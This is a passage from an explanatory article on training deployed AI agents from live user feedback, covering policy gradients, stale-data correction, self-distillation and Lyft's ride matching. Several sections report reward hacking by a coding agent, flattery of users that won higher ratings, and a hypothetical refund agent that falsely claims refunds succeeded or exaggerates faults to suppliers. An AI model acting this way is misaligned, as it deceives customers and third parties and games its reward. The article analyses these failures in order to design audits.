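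Meta's experience suggests that simple filters aren't enough. Han and colleagues tried using a small safety classifier to remove feedback that rewarded unsafe answers, but saw only marginal improvement. They kept the data and relied on a separate safety reward instead.

A shop can at least limit how much each account affects training. If 100 false ratings are enough to change the agent and only the first five from any account are used, one person would need 20 accounts. Accepting ratings only from customers who have actually placed an order would make those accounts more expensive.

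### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that the model will find it harder to get away with. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real programmers have work to do and won't put up with cheating, so each attempted hack becomes, in effect, a bug report. They add that if the reward accurately captures what users want, raising it must improve the model.

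That last step assumes what is in doubt. Composer's two shortcuts worked because the reward didn't capture what programmers wanted. Programmers presumably disliked the broken calls and needless questions, but their annoyance didn't correct the reward. Jackson and colleagues noticed one shortcut by monitoring the rate of editing, and they don't say how they noticed the other. A developer can monitor such figures in a simulator too.

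Users still give a developer a source of information that a simulator lacks. How useful it is depends on what the agent has done:

| What the refund agent does | How the customer reacts | A check that doesn't rely on her |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again for an order number she has given | Notices at once and complains | Count repeated questions |
| Tells her she was right to shout at the courier | Likes the answer | Have an outsider judge the answer |
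| Says that a failed refund went through | Is pleased, then complains days later or not at all | Compare the message with the payment record |
| Exaggerates a fault to the supplier | Likes the refund and never sees the email | Compare the email with what she reported |

Cursor's claim holds best in the first row. Much of Composer's work belongs there because programmers can quickly see when Composer has asked a question instead of fixing a bug. They are less likely to spot a security flaw in code that runs correctly.

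The GPT-4o update also gives the claim some support. OpenAI did not detect the flattery in a small A/B test, but recognised it within two days of the full release from early usage and internal signals, which included user feedback. Users can therefore help a developer discover problems with a model even when their ratings are a poor reward to train it on, but the developer has to read their comments as well as count their ratings.

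In the second row, the reaction itself is misleading. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. People whose chatbot took their side rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. A version published in 2026 under the same title reports three experiments with 2,405 people and reaches the same conclusion.

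The flattery also harms the other person in the conflict, who never gets to rate the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering version was less likely to mention that person or consider their point of view.

Ratings from a real product show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases where the model might distort a user's beliefs, or where the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got more thumbs-ups than average. The data don't establish that the risky behaviour caused the approval, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users.

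Some users recognized a problem with the model's response too late for a rating to help, and others never did. In about 50 cases, people sent personal messages that the model had drafted or coached them to write, and many regretted it almost immediately. Most users who acted on false beliefs that the model had supported kept believing them.

Replacing users' ratings with a trained grader isn't enough. Sharma and colleagues tested a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless responses, and it sometimes preferred the riskier response.

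Theoretical work on unreliable feedback leads to a similar conclusion. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) considers a system that learns from many sources of feedback, most of which mislead it in certain situations. It proves that no way of combining the feedback can solve this, and that outside audits are both necessary and sufficient. The paper is about hostile sources, but customers who can't see that a payment failed will unintentionally mislead the agent just as consistently.

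Audits can be limited to a sample of conversations. In the paper's guarantee for its method, one part of the maximum loss is proportional to √(T/p), where T is the number of interactions and p is the rate of auditing. Cutting audits from 4% of conversations to 1% would double that part of the maximum. With 300 refund requests a day, a shop auditing 4% would compare 12 conversations with the payment records and the agent's emails.

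## Updating the model from a single attempt

A customer asks for a refund only once, so GRPO has no group of attempts to compare. Older methods can learn from a single attempt if they have another way to judge whether a reward was good or bad for that request. They also have to allow for changes in the model between the conversation and the update.

### The policy gradient

Jain's formula for updating the weights, known as the *policy gradient*, covers one action per situation. For an attempt with several actions, and with one useful addition, it becomes

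∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) · (R − b(hₜ)) ]

Here aₜ is the agent's action at step t, hₜ is the history before it, and R is the reward for the whole attempt. The added term b, the *baseline*, estimates the reward the agent could expect at that point. The update still makes each action more or less likely in proportion to a score, but the score is now how much better the attempt went than expected. The average, E, is over many attempts, but a single attempt gives a rough estimate of it, so a trainer can update the model after one conversation.

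Jain's formula has no baseline. Tab doesn't need one because rejected suggestions already earn a negative reward, but other rewards, such as star ratings, do. Suppose a customer gives the agent 2 out of 5. Without a baseline, the reward is still positive, so the update makes everything the agent did in that conversation more likely. Over thousands of conversations, later updates correct this, because actions that earn a 5 are reinforced two and a half times as strongly and the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, but a single update can go in the wrong direction. With a baseline of 3.5, the 2 counts as −1.5, and the update makes those actions less likely.

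Subtracting a baseline doesn't distort the average direction, provided that the baseline doesn't depend on the action:

Σₐ π(a | h) · ∇ log π(a | h) = Σₐ ∇π(a | h) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so changes in the probabilities add up to zero. Multiplying that sum by any baseline still gives zero. A baseline therefore doesn't change the average update, and a good one makes each update less noisy.

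### What can replace the group average

The simplest baseline is the shop's average reward over its recent customers. It is very easy to compute, but it gives the agent credit for being given easy requests.

The second model in PPO, called a *value model*, avoids this by predicting the reward for each situation. It might predict 0.9 for a customer who has her order number and an unopened bottle, and 0.3 for one who has lost her receipt and is already angry. Success then counts as +0.1 with the first customer and +0.7 with the second, and failure as −0.9 and −0.3. PPO trains this model, V, alongside the agent by reducing its squared error, (V − R)². *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) cites a result that an accurate value model gives the least noisy baseline among those that depend only on the situation.

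A value model can also help locate a mistake. If its prediction falls from 0.7 to 0.2 when the agent opens the wrong order, the trainer can assign most of the blame to that step.

An accurate value model is difficult to train. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that predicting the final reward from half a response is extremely hard, and that a wrong prediction can push the update in the wrong direction. The value model needs many examples before it becomes useful, and its early predictions can destabilise training. It also takes up memory, since a model with 70 billion parameters occupies about 140 gigabytes and a separate value model of the same size doubles that. A shop with 300 requests a day could train its value model in a simulator first, but the predictions would then reflect how simulated customers behave.

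Some developers accept these drawbacks even when they could repeat the task. GRPO must wait for the slowest attempt in each group, and *Li²SAO* (2026) notes that during the wait the policy moves further from the version that produced the data. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses one attempt per task and a value model.

Another solution is to build the comparison into the reward. Wang and colleagues' OpenClaw-RL, which trains personal assistants during use, scores each reply +1, 0 or −1. Each request has only one reply, so the system uses the score itself in place of R − b, which is the same as setting b to zero. This works less well for an agent that is already good. If 90% of its replies earn +1 and the rest earn −1, the average is 0.8. With that average as the baseline, a success would count as +0.2 and a failure as −1.8. With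 a baseline of zero, they count equally, and most updates reinforce what the agent already does.

### How data goes stale

Each model update leaves the existing data one version out of date. As Jain explains, Cursor deploys the new version to collect fresh data. It has enough users to discard the old data. The shop would need almost a week to collect 2,000 conversations, so it will want to use them more than once.

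Data can go stale within a single round of training. Suppose the shop collects 256 conversations from one checkpoint and trains on them eight at a time. By the last of the 32 updates, the model has already changed 31 times since those conversations. According to AI Engineer, Malde raised a similar difficulty when his audience asked about learning in real time. With 10,000 attempts in progress across a product, even attempts that are collected continuously may no longer match the current model by the time it is trained on them.

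Even before the first update, the program that serves customers and the program that trains the model may calculate slightly different probabilities from identical weights. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) shows that this difference alone can trigger the usual safeguards against stale data.

### A 1% difference per token

The usual correction for stale data is the *probability ratio*:

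ρ = π_new(a | h) / π_old(a | h)

Suppose the old version looked up the customer's account in 600 of 1,000 conversations, asked for an order number in 300 and gave an immediate refund in 100. The new version would take these actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05. Dividing the new probabilities by the old ones gives ratios of 1, about 1.17 and 0.5, so the 300 questions count as 350 and the 100 refunds as 50. The reweighted log then has the mix of actions that the new version would have produced. To calculate these ratios, the shop needs the old version's probabilities for its actions, either from a record made at the time or from a saved copy of that version. Reweighting can't account for actions the old version never took.

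A language model's action is a sequence of tokens, and the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the new version gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the old version did, the ratio for the response is

1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000

One conversation would count as much as 21,000 ordinary ones and outweigh everything else the shop collected that day. If each probability were 1% lower instead, the ratio would be about 1/23,000 and the conversation would hardly count. Real differences go both ways and partly cancel. If each were independent and equally likely to be 1% up or down, the ratio for 1,000 tokens would typically be between about 0.7 and 1.4. But training pushes the probabilities of related tokens in the same direction, and an agent that makes dozens of tool calls can easily produce many thousands of tokens.

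Most methods avoid the product by giving each token its own ratio, which is only 1.01 in this example. This is less accurate, because a token's own ratio doesn't reflect how likely the new version was to reach that point in the response, which depends on all the tokens before it. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) argues that this approximation makes training unstable when the data is very stale. GSPO, a variant of GRPO, takes the geometric mean of the ratios across the response, as *EPIC* (2026) explains. That also gives 1.01 here, however long the response, but every token gets the same correction even if only a few tokens' probabilities have changed.

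### Clipping and its price

*Clipping* limits how far the ratio can influence an update. If A is the advantage, PPO and GRPO maximise

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where ε is often 0.2. Suppose a successful refund conversation contains a token to which the old version gave a probability of 0.10. Training can raise that probability to 0.12, where the ratio reaches 1.2. Beyond that, the formula gives no further benefit, so this conversation stops pushing the token up. In a failed conversation, the push downwards would stop at 0.08.

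A small experiment suggests that clipping can work very well. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes training a model with about a billion parameters on school maths problems, with 32 updates from each batch of attempts. Fresh data gave an accuracy of 52.6%. Two methods with clipped ratios scored between 52.1% and 53.8%, so the old data did not measurably reduce their accuracy. Using the old data without correction gave 48.1% and 49.1% in two runs, and using ratios without clipping gave 48.0% and 46.3%. In one of the two runs, the unclipped correction clearly did more harm than no correction, because it magnified the effect of the few tokens whose probabilities had changed most.

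Reusing data more heavily can worsen the final result even when training is stable. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), GRPO training on a number puzzle was stable with both eight and sixteen updates per batch, but the final reward was 0.72 with eight and 0.66 with sixteen.

Clipping biases the update and wastes data. Once a token's ratio passes the limit, that token stops contributing to the update, and the older the data, the more tokens this affects. *BAPO* (2025) reports that staler data also led to less stable training and a faster fall in entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different choices. A model with low entropy explores less. *GIPO* (2026) replaces the sharp limit with a gradual one, so that tokens with extreme ratios still contribute, but less. For agents with long attempts, *Stabilizing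 Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent* (2025) estimates how much clipping has distorted each update and shrinks the most distorted ones.

For a shop with little data, a sensible compromise is to record the probabilities, make a few clipped updates from each batch, and then collect new conversations. If the share of clipped tokens keeps rising, the shop is probably reusing its data too much.

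### Feedback on every token

Even a fresh reward is only one number for an entire conversation. Malde compares it with getting an essay back marked 87 out of 100, with no comments. He sets out four requirements for learning from real use: the tasks should come from users, the current model should produce the attempts, one attempt per task should be enough, and the feedback should cover every token. According to AI Engineer, he compares existing methods roughly as follows. The last row is the approach he prefers:

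| Method | Tasks from users | Attempts by the current model | One attempt per task | Feedback on every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training on preferences | Yes | No | No, it needs pairs | No |
| GRPO | No | Yes | No, it needs groups | No |
| Self-distillation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These are typical arrangements, not fixed limits. Tencent's completion model, for instance, used supervised fine-tuning on code that its users had written.

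Self-distillation gets feedback on every token from the words of the customer's reply. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, describe a version that needs no reward model, ratings or labels. It works in four steps:

1. The model reads the conversation so far, x, and writes an answer, y.
2. The user replies with a message, o.
3. The same model reads x again, this time with o included as a message from the future. It writes nothing new. Instead, the training program calculates how likely the model would now be to produce each token of its original answer.
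4. Training raises the probability of tokens that became more likely once the model had the reply, and lowers the probability of those that became less likely.

The advantage of token i is

Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<i₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<i₎) ]

where y₍<i₎ stands for the tokens before it. This number takes the place of R − b in the policy gradient. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers YES, then adds that water is wet, and the user complains. Suppose, with invented figures, that the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers that of the comma after it from 0.5 to 0.05. The advantages are log 1.5 ≈ +0.41 and log 0.1 ≈ −2.30. A single poor rating would have penalised the correct answer along with the unwanted words.

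The same update also brings the model's predictions closer to those it makes when it can see the reply. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, on average, their token-by-token method reduces the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, a measure of how far apart they are. If a reply has nothing to do with the answer, the two sets are nearly identical and the model hardly changes. For example, the advantages were close to zero when a simulated request for an email was followed by a question about 27 × 4.

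### Results from logged conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this on logged conversations, not live users. They used 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a collection of real chats selected for containing feedback, which gave them about 50,000 answers that users had replied to. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written these answers, which the researchers used to train much smaller models. They had no record of the original token probabilities, so they couldn't calculate probability ratios. They applied the method anyway and acknowledge that this biases the updates.

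The table shows the scores of one model, Qwen3-8B, before training, after training on WildFeedback, and after training on an equally large random sample of chats:

| Test | Before | Chats with feedback | Random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
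| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, and the researchers give no error margins for them. Language models judged the answers in three of the five tests. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved from 37.9 to 46.1 on general requests but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard maths and coding. The replies seem to matter, because when the researchers trained Qwen3-4B just to copy the logged answers, its score on general requests dropped to 18.9.

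A second set of experiments updated models continually, but with simulated users. One simulated user liked short, casual summaries for beginners. A judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. The same language model played the user and the judge, which may have made the task easier. The trained model also did about as well as an untrained one that had the user's preferences in its instructions, and sometimes better. If a preference fits in a sentence, a company could put it in the instructions instead of training the model.

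The method learns nothing from an answer that gets no reply, and about 6,000 of the original 20,000 conversations in WildFeedback had no reply. This matters for refunds because the agent often uses its last message to say whether the money is coming.

The model can also learn the wrong thing from a reply. Under idealised assumptions, Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the method increases a hidden reward that the user is trying to maximise. This is useful only if the user knows what happened, but a customer may thank the agent for a refund that never went through. The researchers warn that users could also steer the model towards misleading or unsafe answers, and that the method can't distinguish good-faith replies from hostile ones.

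### Votes and hints in OpenClaw-RL

Wang and colleagues use each reply twice. A judge model first votes on the agent's answer. It gives +1 if the task moves forward, −1 if the user corrects the answer or repeats the request, and 0 if the reaction is unclear. With several votes, the majority decides. The judge then turns any usable correction in the reply into a *hint* of one to three sentences, and the original model rescores its answer given the hint. For example, "You should have checked the file first" produces both a vote and a hint, while "Thanks, looks good" produces only a vote.

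The two signals go into one loss, the quantity that training reduces:

L = w₁ · L_vote + w₂ · L_hint

Wang and colleagues set both weights to 1. L_vote is the clipped loss from PPO, with the vote as the advantage. L_hint moves the model towards the predictions it makes when given the hint.

A bad hint can change those predictions so much that training becomes unstable. The system therefore writes three candidate hints and chooses the one that least changes which tokens the model favours. It also caps the change in any token's log-probability at 1 in either direction, so the comma in the earlier example would count as −1 instead of −2.30. In a separate experiment with a tool-using model, half of the responses eventually exceeded the length limit without the cap, compared with a fifth with it.

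In all the experiments on personal assistants, a language model, Qwen3-32B, simulated the users: a student who wanted homework answers without bold text or numbered lists, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading comments, and a teacher who wanted friendly ones. The researchers counted how many sessions it took before the assistant's first response suited the user three times in a row. The system updated the assistant after every 16 samples. These are averages over the three users and five runs:

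| Method | One model shared by all three | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, which stores notes | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, which stores notes | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining votes and hints worked better than using either alone, but it beat storing notes and leaving the weights unchanged only when the three users shared a model rather than each having their own. Wang and colleagues suggest that sharing helped because the users' preferences were related, which may not be true of a shop's customers. The choice of hints also mattered. In a test with a larger model, votes plus randomly chosen hints took 16.1 sessions, about the same as the 15.8 for votes alone.

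A model could also easily meet the criteria without doing good work. A grading comment passed if it had at least 100 tokens, and a teacher's comment passed if it contained phrases such as "well done". The counts measure how quickly a model picks up a style, not whether it marks homework correctly.

The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* reports that, in an earlier version of the work, a score for how well responses matched the simulated student's preferences rose from 0.17 to 0.76 after eight updates. This is a different measure from the session counts, so the two can't be compared directly.

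In a shop, the judge's instructions could reward harmful actions and penalize correct ones. Under these instructions, an agent's action counts as successful and deserves a positive score when a tool returns a result without an error. If the refund agent emailed the supplier a false claim about two faulty bottles, it could earn +1 as soon as the email program reported the message as sent. The supplier's reaction would come too late to affect that vote. The judge must also treat any request for a change as negative, so the agent could lose a point for doing what a customer first asked if she then switched from a refund to store credit.

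### Learning when the trainer can't reach the user's systems

A company that supplies refund agents to many shops may receive records of the agents' conversations but have no access to the shops' databases, so it can't run a new attempt. The records may also contain no reward. *Online Experiential Learning*, proposed by Dong and colleagues, turns such records into written lessons and then trains the lessons into the model's weights.

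In the first stage, a model reads the attempts one at a time, together with the lessons it has already collected, and adds a few new ones. The second stage starts from points partway through stored attempts. At each point, the current model writes a new response without the lessons. A frozen copy of the model reads the same history and the lessons, e, and training reduces the distance between their predictions:

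L = KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_frozen(· | e, x) )

No program carries out the new response and no customer sees it, so the trainer doesn't need the shop's systems. The current model writes the response, so the trainer also doesn't need probability ratios to correct for old responses, even though the histories come from an earlier version of the model. After training, the company sends the improved model to the shops and collects new records.

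The model had to work out the rules of both test games. In one, the goal was to cross a three-by-three grid without falling into a hole, and in the other it was to push a box to a target. In the box puzzle, a small model solved 7.5% of the maps at first, 18.2% with the lessons in its context window, and 21.4% after training, without the lessons. With the raw records instead of lessons, it solved 10.9% in context and only 7.8% after training. The lessons also had to suit the model. On the grid, a model that started at 7.3% reached 31.1% with lessons from its own attempts, but 22.7% with lessons from a larger model.

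Each round of training used 1,280 or 6,400 attempts, which a shop with 300 requests a day would need about four days or three weeks to collect. A customer-service lesson is also harder to verify than the rule of a game. In the game, a hole in the grid always ends the attempt, and the game's output shows it. If the agent wrongly concludes that customers who mention a gift never have an order number, training could spread that mistake to every shop. Somebody should read the lessons before training, which is easier than inspecting a change in the weights.

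### Long attempts and hints that give the answer away

The tests by Kleine Buening, Wang and their colleagues mostly involve short answers or short sessions. Malde says that when his company, Trajectory, tried self-distillation on agents that made 50 to 100 tool calls per attempt, training became unstable at about 120 billion parameters. Accuracy fluctuated, results varied between runs, and the models made errors in their tool calls and stopped following their usual formatting.

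These are a founder's claims about a method his company sells, and AI Engineer's account includes no scores. The explanation is plausible, though. In a long attempt, the agent may take a route that its better-informed copy would have avoided at the start. From then on, the copy favours turning back at almost every step, so training makes words such as "wait", "but" and "maybe" more likely. According to Malde, the model eventually keeps reconsidering instead of finishing the task.

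To address this, Trajectory weights each step by how much the two sets of predictions differ. If the predictions diverge early and stay apart, training concentrates on the first wrong step. If the agent later recovers, the detour gets little weight, but the recovery still counts. Malde doesn't give the formula for these weights.

His other problem is *hint leakage*, in which the model learns to act on information it won't have. In one example, a hint revealed that the answer to a maths problem was 000, and the trained model's reasoning started from 000 and worked backwards. Similarly, suppose the refund agent can't find an order, and the customer replies that her sister bought the bottle. Training on that reply might teach the agent to search for a sister's account, when it should learn to ask who placed the order.

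Trajectory uses another language model to filter its hints. For example, when a user can't log in, the filter replaces "the login token has expired" with advice to search the logs. The company also compares the model's predictions given half of a hint with its predictions given the whole hint, and combines them to soften the update. Malde says that a 120-billion-parameter model trained with these changes beat a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on APEX-Agents, a set of office tasks from Mercor that often need over 100 tool calls. He didn't publish the size of the improvement or describe the other model.

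Independent work supports parts of Malde's diagnosis. *PBSD* (2026) warns that imitating a better-informed copy may leak information and destabilise training, and *DemoPSD* (2026) lists several recent papers that study leakage or a decline in reasoning. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reviews an experiment on hints in which a strong model taught a weaker one. The weaker model scored 63.0 on a set of exam questions when the teacher had no hints, 59.5 when the teacher had the final answers, and 71.3 when the teacher had a list of steps without the working. This fits Malde's preference for the hint "search the logs" over one that names the fault.

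*Keep Policy Gradient in Charge* (2026) comes closest to testing the instability he describes. It reports a negative result for training an agent to match a better-informed version of itself on long tasks with tools. Its alternative method uses a checked reward to judge whether an attempt was good, and uses the extra information only to divide the credit or blame among the attempt's steps. But the method does this by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, and a customer with a leaking bottle provides only one attempt.

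## Late outcomes, changing conditions and forgetting

The customer with the leaking bottle may not know for weeks whether she will get her money back. Meanwhile, the shop's prices and rules change, and the shop keeps updating its agent. Each update can make the agent worse at something it could already do.

### Verdicts that arrive 144 releases late

Jackson and colleagues can release a new version of Composer every five hours. Suppose the shop updates its refund agent just as often, and a customer disputes a refund through her bank, which takes 30 days (720 hours) to decide. By then the shop has replaced the agent 720/5 = 144 times. The bank's decision applies to the old version, and the corrections for stale data become unreliable over so many updates. At 300 requests a day, the shop has also handled 9,000 more requests, and the agent may have repeated its mistake in many of them.

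The shop can train on an earlier signal, predict the verdict, or wait for it:

| Source of the reward | Example | Releases since the conversation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early proxy | Customer's rating within the hour | 0 or 1 | Misses whatever she discovers later |
| Learned prediction | Estimated chance of a dispute | 0 or 1 | Unreliable for new kinds of behaviour |
| Waiting | Bank's decision | 144 | Describes an old agent in old conditions |

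An early proxy fails when the immediate reaction and the final result conflict. For example, a customer may be pleased when the agent falsely promises a refund, but the refund never arrives. Similarly, code that is still in a project after an hour can contain a bug that appears a month later.

To predict verdicts, the shop can train a second model on old conversations with known outcomes. This model can use facts the customer doesn't know, such as a failed payment. But its training data only covers how earlier agents behaved. If a new version of the agent refuses in an unusually soothing way, the prediction is little more than a guess, and training will favour any wording that the second model scores too highly.

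Waiting avoids these errors only if the shop handles unfinished cases properly. Suppose 4% of refund requests eventually lead to a dispute, but customers file only a quarter of those disputes in the first week. The dispute rate will be 1% for last week's conversations and 4% for those from two months ago, even if the agent hasn't changed. A training program that counts every undisputed case as a success will therefore overrate the newest version of the agent.

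A reasonable compromise is to train on predicted outcomes and use each month's actual outcomes to correct the predictor. The shop could also release new versions less often. With weekly releases, a 30-day outcome would come from a version only about four releases old.

### One result for twenty steps

Even an immediate verdict doesn't show which step caused it. Working out which steps were responsible is called *credit assignment*. Suppose a refund takes 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 97% of the time, and a single error spoils the result. The agent then succeeds in 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, of its attempts and fails in the other 46%. In a failed attempt, the chance that any particular step was wrong is 0.03/0.456, or about 6.6%. If a training update discourages all 20 steps of failed attempts equally, about 93% of the steps it discourages were correct.

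Scoring each step finds the mistake much sooner than averaging final results over thousands of attempts. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *OLIVIA*, which develops a method for teaching an agent which tool to use next. In artificial decisions where the best option was known, the method chose it 36.2% of the time with a reward only at the end, and 98.0% of the time with a reward at every step. Adding the final reward to the step rewards raised this only to 98.2%. The artificial rewards followed the same linear pattern that the method assumes, so the gap would probably be smaller on real work.

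Scoring individual steps also requires knowing what a good step looks like. In their tests on tool use, Yu and colleagues gave a step 1 point if the tool was on a reference list for that task and 0 otherwise. An agent that found a better route with a different tool would have received 0 for that step. The shop can safely score steps that it can check against a record, such as opening the right order or describing the fault accurately to the supplier. It has no such record for the choice between offering a lid and store credit, so it needs the final result to score that choice.

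### Four ways that live conditions change

A verdict can also go out of date because the world has changed since the conversation. Behdin and colleagues distinguish four sources of change, which all apply to the shop:

- **The agent's own actions.** If the agent gives refunds to customers who threaten a bad review, more customers will threaten one. Recommendation systems change their users' tastes in the same way.
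- **Outside events.** Returns rise after Christmas, a courier goes on strike, or a supplier starts using weaker seals.
- **New goals.** The shop may cut its return period from 30 days to 14. Stored rewards will then teach the old rule unless the shop rescores them.
- **New situations.** A customer may send an AI-generated photo of a broken bottle, which no earlier conversation contained. The worst cases are rare and very costly, and an agent that has never met one may treat it as impossible.

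Better simulation helps with outside events that developers can foresee, such as Christmas returns. It is harder to simulate how people adapt to the agent, because the agent is changing too.

### The case for freezing a model

Behdin and colleagues argue that an agent should never stop learning if it can't fully master its environment and still receives a usable reward. They illustrate this with a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A fixed policy eventually fails, while one that keeps learning continues to work.

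They agree that some agents can stop learning. A checkers program that has solved the game has nothing left to learn. Gazi and colleagues give the example of an agent that beat champion players at the racing game Gran Turismo with a fixed policy. Its developers could train it extensively in the game itself, and the rules and physics didn't change afterwards.

A shop can adapt its agent to new conditions without changing the model's weights. If the return period becomes 14 days, the shop can edit the agent's instructions the same day. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* points out that such edits are easy to make, inspect and reverse. Regular weight updates require protection against false feedback and forgetting, and a way to audit and undo each update.

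Developers can also test a frozen model thoroughly before customers use it. Behdin and colleagues argue that a frozen model will become less safe as conditions change. That is a good reason not to freeze a model forever, but a shop can freeze each version for a month and then retrain. Behdin and colleagues accept that this retraining is a form of continual learning. They object mainly that people decide when it happens, so the agent can adapt only to changes that people notice. In a shop that pays out money, the time between retrainings also gives staff a chance to notice if the agent has started lying about failed payments.

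They acknowledge that their argument covers only rewards that developers can trust. Developers can't trust a refund agent's ratings when customers can't see what happened. For this shop, it makes sense to put new facts and rules in the instructions and to use weight updates only for things that nobody can write down, such as which way of refusing keeps a customer calm.

### What Lyft learned from each ride

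Lyft, the American ride-hailing company, had a reliable reward and an environment that changed by the minute. In *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023) describe how Lyft replaced its method of matching drivers with riders. The work began in early 2020, when the pandemic upset demand, and Lyft launched the new system everywhere in late 2021. Azagirre and colleagues believe it was the first documented ride-matching system to learn in real time.

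Sending the nearest driver to each passenger ignores where the ride will leave the driver. A trip to an airport that is short of drivers helps the next passengers there, while a trip to an empty suburb may leave the driver idle. Lyft therefore estimates V(s), the amount an available driver at place and time s can expect to earn over the next few hours.

The system learns from ride requests and their fares, drivers' positions, and the matches that result. After each match, it updates the value of the driver's starting point:

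V(s) ← V(s) + α · (r + γᵈ · V(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the fare, s′ is the destination, d is the length of the trip, γ discounts later earnings, and α sets how far one trip can move the estimate.

In an example from Azagirre and colleagues, one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. earns $300 before logging off and another earns $150, so the value of Oakland at that time is the average, $225. A ride to San Francisco pays $45. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driver arriving there can expect to earn another $200. Ignoring the discount, the bracket is 45 + 200 − 225 = +$20. With α at 0.01, Oakland's value rises by 20 cents. A $50 ride to a suburb with a value of $150 gives 50 + 150 − 225 = −$25, so the ride with the higher fare is worse for the driver.

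Every few seconds, Lyft pairs waiting riders with available drivers by choosing the set of pairings with the highest total of these bracketed amounts, adjusted for the chance of a cancellation.

This method, called temporal-difference learning, also deals with late outcomes. A driver's total for the day isn't known for hours, so the method uses its estimate for San Francisco in place of the part that hasn't happened yet. If that estimate is wrong, the estimate for Oakland will be off too, until later rides from San Francisco correct the error. Idle time lowers a value slightly every four seconds. When Miami ran short of drivers on New Year's Eve, its values rose above the previous week's, then came back down a few days later.

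Lyft calculated each value by adding numbers for the neighbourhood, time of day, vehicle type and similar factors. Azagirre and colleagues considered neural networks too opaque to update in real time in such a critical system. Even so, winning support within the company was difficult, according to Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a Win-Win-Win*.

### Switching a whole city on and off

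Each match moves a driver, which changes the choices available for the next match. *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes the same effect in Uber's market. This effect rules out an ordinary A/B test, because both groups of riders would share the same drivers. If the new system spread drivers around the city better, riders matched by the old system would benefit too, and the test would understate the gain. The test would overstate the gain if the new system took the best-placed drivers away from those riders.

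Lyft used a *switchback test*, which gives everyone in a city the same system at any one time and alternates between the old and new systems. In a simplified version with one-hour blocks, a random draw decides which system runs in the first hour on Monday, and the other runs in the second. Another draw decides the order for the third and fourth hours, and so on. The following week reverses the schedule, so over the two weeks both systems run in every hour of the week, including the Monday rush hour. Each region has its own draws.

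After a switch to the new system, drivers needed time to reach better places, and most measurements took two to three hours to settle. Lyft therefore needed blocks of more than four hours, and it discarded data around each switch. A week contains 168 one-hour blocks but fewer than 42 of the longer ones, so the test needed many cities and about a month.

With the new system, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%. Riders cancelled 3% less often, and the share of rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. Using internal models, Lyft estimated that the system brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue, from millions of additional rides. The paper, written mostly by current and former Lyft employees, doesn't give starting rates or error margins for these results.

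Behdin and colleagues present Lyft as evidence for continuous learning, but the test compared the new system with matching that didn't use these forecasts. Earlier systems elsewhere had learned such values from past data and then kept them fixed for a period, such as a week. A third arm with fixed values would have shown how much of the gain came from updating them live. The switchback test also can't detect slow effects, such as drivers starting their day in a different place, because these carry over into the hours when the old system is running.

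### Why matching drivers is easier than handling refunds

Lyft's system only decides how to pair riders with drivers, whereas a refund agent can write any sentence to anyone. A bad match usually loses someone a few minutes or some earnings, and Lyft can switch the system off within the hour, but a false email to a supplier is harder to undo.

Lyft's reward is also clearer than the shop's. The fare is in dollars, and Lyft knows both the fare and the destination when it makes the match. The shop's reward comes from customers' replies, which the agent can influence.

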